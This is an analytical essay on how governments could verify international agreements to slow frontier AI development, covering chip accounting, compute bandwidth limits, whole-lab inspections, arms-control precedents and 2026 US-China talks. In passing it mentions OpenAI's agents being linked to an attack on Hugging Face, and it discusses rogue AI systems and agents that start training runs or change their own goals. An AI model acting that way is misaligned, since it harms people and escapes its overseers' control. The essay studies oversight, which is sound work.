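Some writers propose an international agency modelled on the IAEA. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not necessarily reflect the UN's position, describes a reporting system that such an agency could run. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its own government or an international body. The chip supplier would check the notification before giving the developer access to the chips. Governments could later add licences, so that only certified developers from participating countries could rent large amounts of compute.

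The Board considers inspecting projects in other countries technically feasible. Inspections would work best against a private developer hiding a project from its own government, because the cloud company would have no reason to help. They would work badly if the government controlled both the developer and the data centre. The Board also warns that developers could rent chips in countries outside the system.

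### Counting chips and visiting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments themselves may try to cheat, and would have inspectors track the chips. The inspectors would first locate the chips using governments' declarations, visits to data centres and checks at chip factories. They would then install cameras to make sure that no chips left the declared sites. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

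Tracking chips is easier than finding data centres, partly because few companies make chips. A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Fewer governments would need to take part if export controls had already concentrated the chips in a few countries.

The inspectors' chip count would never exactly match the manufacturers' records. Suppose the records show that a country received 5 million H100s, and inspectors find 4.9 million. The missing 100,000 are only 2% of the total, but in 90 days at 40% of peak speed they could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Some will have broken or been scrapped, and an honest government may not know where the rest are. Inspectors would need a rule for how many missing chips justify an accusation, as nuclear inspectors have for plutonium.

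Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check whether the results matched. For the reruns, they would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly but give the group a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, a link carrying one megabyte a second could handle 250,000 tokens a second. Training requires groups to exchange far more data. A full set of corrections to a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is about 140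 gigabytes and would take about 39 hours to cross the same link. A training run needs many thousands of such corrections. Engineers could probably impose the limit with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, the training methods that let distant sites exchange results less often would also weaken this limit.

Most of the other methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* need years of research and development. The paper still concludes that, given substantial political will, governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed those agreements very soon, because greater access can often replace missing technology.

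The UN Scientific Advisory Board is also fairly hopeful about simple checks. It thinks outsiders can verify some things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where that compute is, and whether the developer runs the safety tests it promised. It is less sure about checks built into chips, which would take a few years to develop and spread. Experts' estimates for a version that rival governments could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility." Baker and Scher both took part in the expert discussion behind the brief, so its agreement with their work is only partly independent.

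### Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

In August 2026, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposed a much more intrusive method called whole-lab inspection. About a week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

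Under the proposal, American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could see roughly what the company's head of security sees but could not change anything. AI systems could help them search for possible violations.

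This access would let governments agree on more precise rules than a limit on training compute. For example, they might ban AI systems from designing their own successors. Inspectors would check whether the jobs using the most compute were research into more capable models. They could also check how long agents work without supervision and whether agents can start training runs. If governments limited the training that follows the main run, inspectors could measure how much that training improved a model, and allow improvements in some fields, such as medicine, but not others.

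| Proposal | What governments would have to allow | What could start soon | How it would find hidden projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with advance notice | Reports of large training runs to an outside body | Reports that cloud companies check | Cloud companies would notice customers who had not reported |
| Chip accounting and site visits | Counts, cameras and visits at data centres and chip factories | Counts, cameras and interviews | Inspectors would compare the chips made with the chips found |
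| Whole-lab inspection | A rival's inspectors reading company files and questioning staff | Access to the logs that companies already keep | Inspectors would use chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use |

### Would it work without new technology?

According to AI Frontiers, governments could carry out whole-lab inspections without any new inventions. This is plausible for a company that isn't trying to deceive its inspectors, because it already keeps most of the records they would need. AI Frontiers compares starting an unapproved training run under inspection to taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison fits a run that occupies a whole data centre, but not the small experiments behind many algorithmic improvements, which may need only a few chips.

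The claim is weaker if the company's government wants it to cheat. Inspectors would rely on monitoring systems that the company runs, so its staff could keep a secret project out of the logs and discuss it only in person. The inspectors could look for chips drawing power without a matching job in the logs. But they would need measuring equipment that the company couldn't tamper with, and researchers have tested the power-cable probe on only one chip. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest level of audit for this situation but judged such an audit infeasible for now.

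Inspectors could also have the right records and misunderstand them. OpenAI had all its own logs in July 2026, yet took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Foreign inspectors would know a company's systems less well than its staff do, although they might be more willing to suspect a serious problem.

### Trade secrets

AI Frontiers answers the objection about trade secrets by arguing that companies can't keep them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or threaten staff, break into networks or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. If China can already steal most of what an American company knows, admitting Chinese inspectors does the company little harm.

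This is a reasonable point about a single discovery, since one careless employee can reveal it. But spies usually get fragments and don't know which are important, whereas an inspector could read the whole code base and ask an engineer to explain it. The loss would also be permanent. If the agreement collapsed after a year, each country would keep whatever its inspectors had learned, and the country that had been behind would be better placed to race.

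American companies do not yet give this much access even to the evaluators they choose themselves, and they would probably resist giving Chinese officials more than those evaluators get.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests ways for inspections to reveal less. Two governments could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for sensitive tests. They could also use the sealed areas in recent chips to run a test that both had read, so that each learned only the result. The Board cautions that these areas are probably not secure against every government. AI Frontiers argues against waiting for such tools, and expresses hope that a slowdown would give governments time to develop them.

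### Finding what the companies have not declared

Whole-lab inspections would not reveal a laboratory that nobody had disclosed, however much inspectors learned about the companies they visited. To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers would require the leading chip producers to hand over detailed records of production and sales. Inspectors would compare these records with the declared data centres, then check satellite images and electricity use as a further precaution. The most intrusive proposal would therefore look for hidden projects in the same way as ordinary chip accounting.

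The Megaspeed case suggests that the records are not good enough yet, but they may improve. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei backs a proposal to require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Members of Congress were negotiating to include the proposal in a defence bill.

Nvidia's records would not cover Huawei's chips. If the United States suspected China of hiding a project, it would have to trust sales figures from a Chinese company or station inspectors at Chinese chip factories. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia alone could handle a large secret training run. Inspectors at the factories could count new chips before anyone hid them, but China would probably have to let them in while the United States was still trying to stop it from making better chips.

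People may be the best source of information about a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. Nuclear inspectors have also relied on tips to find undeclared sites. But informants take a much greater risk in a closed country like China than in the United States, so this source would probably work less well there.

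AI Frontiers adds that if a country refused inspection, its rival could still slow it down by restricting its supply of chips, sabotaging key suppliers or corrupting its training data. A government facing these threats might negotiate, but it could also hide its data centres, because a rival would be able to use inspectors' reports to choose targets.

### Koonin's doubts about agreements

Even a perfect system of inspection would fail if governments refused to join it or later withdrew. Koonin thinks they would, because countries keep agreements only when compliance requires little sacrifice. His main example is climate policy, where governments signed agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, and then some withdrew, revised their targets or reported compliance while their emissions rose. He blames the incentives rather than the negotiators, because the costs of cutting emissions fall immediately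 on particular industries, while he sees the benefits as distant, uncertain and shared with countries that did nothing.

He finds the same pattern in weapons agreements. Countries that signed the chemical and biological weapons conventions repeatedly violated them. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons worked only where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure. He expects AI to be even harder to control because it offers both military and economic advantages, and the temptation to cheat will grow with those advantages. He also expects open societies to comply visibly and authoritarian governments to treat compliance as optional, so an agreement would mainly restrain the countries he worries about least.

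The climate comparison overlooks how few countries are at the frontier of AI. Nearly 200 governments have joined the Paris Agreement, and if most of them did nothing, the global result would not change much. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters that China was second to the United States in AI and suggested that no other country was close. If that is right, each of the two could become much safer by restraining a single rival. AI Frontiers argues that a rogue AI system or an AI-enabled terrorist attack could harm both countries whichever one had built the model, so both have selfish reasons to want inspections. Those reasons will only persuade governments that believe the danger is serious, and a government that thinks the main danger is coming second will reach Koonin's conclusion.

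Koonin also argues that restraint on AI would be politically hard to sustain because it could delay better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. This is a strong objection to a long halt in all development, but a weaker one to an agreement that only requires countries to admit inspectors, or one that exempts narrow scientific systems, as AI Frontiers suggests.

Instead of a comprehensive treaty, Koonin recommends agreements on a few uses of AI that do severe harm and have few benefits:

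- lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control;
- the design of biological or chemical weapons;
- attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Governments would give up less under such agreements, so they might be more willing to sign and keep them. But these agreements would often be harder to inspect than a limit on large training runs. For example, counting chips would not have revealed the search for toxic molecules that researchers ran on their own server. Koonin's model for these agreements is the screening of DNA orders. That screening works because the buyer needs a physical product from a supplier, whereas an attack on a nuclear command system requires no such purchase.

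### American inspectors at Soviet missile bases

AI Frontiers' best evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspection is a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to check. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked vehicles leaving it that were large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

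Later treaties covered long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile, have its nose cone removed and count the warheads.

This history counts against Koonin's claim that authoritarian governments will treat compliance as optional. The Soviet Union was secretive and was cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention at the time, but it let American officers into its missile bases. Apart from a gap of about a year, inspections continued until the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

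Nuclear arms inspections revealed much less than whole-lab inspection would. A host country could keep its warheads under covers while inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. Chip accounting, which tracks how many chips a country has and where they are, is the closer parallel. A guard post like the one at Votkinsk could also help at a chip factory, although an AI chip is far easier to smuggle past the gate than a missile.

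Secret weapons mattered less to the two superpowers than a secret AI project might today. Each had thousands of warheads, so hiding ten more would have gained either side almost nothing. AI inspectors would need to be much surer than nuclear inspectors that they had found everything if one hidden training run could produce a decisive lead. The same level of certainty might be good enough if a lead of a few months mattered little.

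The end of the system supports Koonin, because governments kept its agreements only while they found them useful, although they did so for decades. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, an accusation Russia denied. Inspections under that treaty had already ended in 2001. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

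### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but neither has announced plans for inspections. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November and that the countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement was nearly identical but called it an AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

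Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would later make it easier to agree on what inspectors should look for. The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding during an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But each government would decide what to report, and couldn't report incidents its own companies hadn't noticed.

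Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

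The understanding on military AI resembles the first of Koonin's narrow agreements, and it shows their weakness. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action. A drone that waits for permission to fire may need only a small software change to fire without it, and its owner could make that change after an inspector had left.

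udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, says the governments confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. There seem to be no public reports of what the meeting achieved, or that it took place.

Trump's position allows modest rules but probably not an international inspectorate. He said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation." Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead in AI, a goal that would make it hard to share companies' methods with Chinese inspectors.

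Some prominent Chinese experts also oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. The experts were responding to essays published on 30 November, in which Amodei and OpenAI's leaders argued for limits on advanced AI. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. He called a six-week delay at his own company "very substantial," because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The American government would be reluctant to impose a longer wait unless it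 could check that Chinese developers were waiting too.

The Chinese experts did support working with the United States on safety. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Reporting incidents would require far less of either government than admitting inspectors. Each could check the other's reports against its own intelligence agencies' findings to learn whether the other was honest about its failures before trusting it with anything more important.
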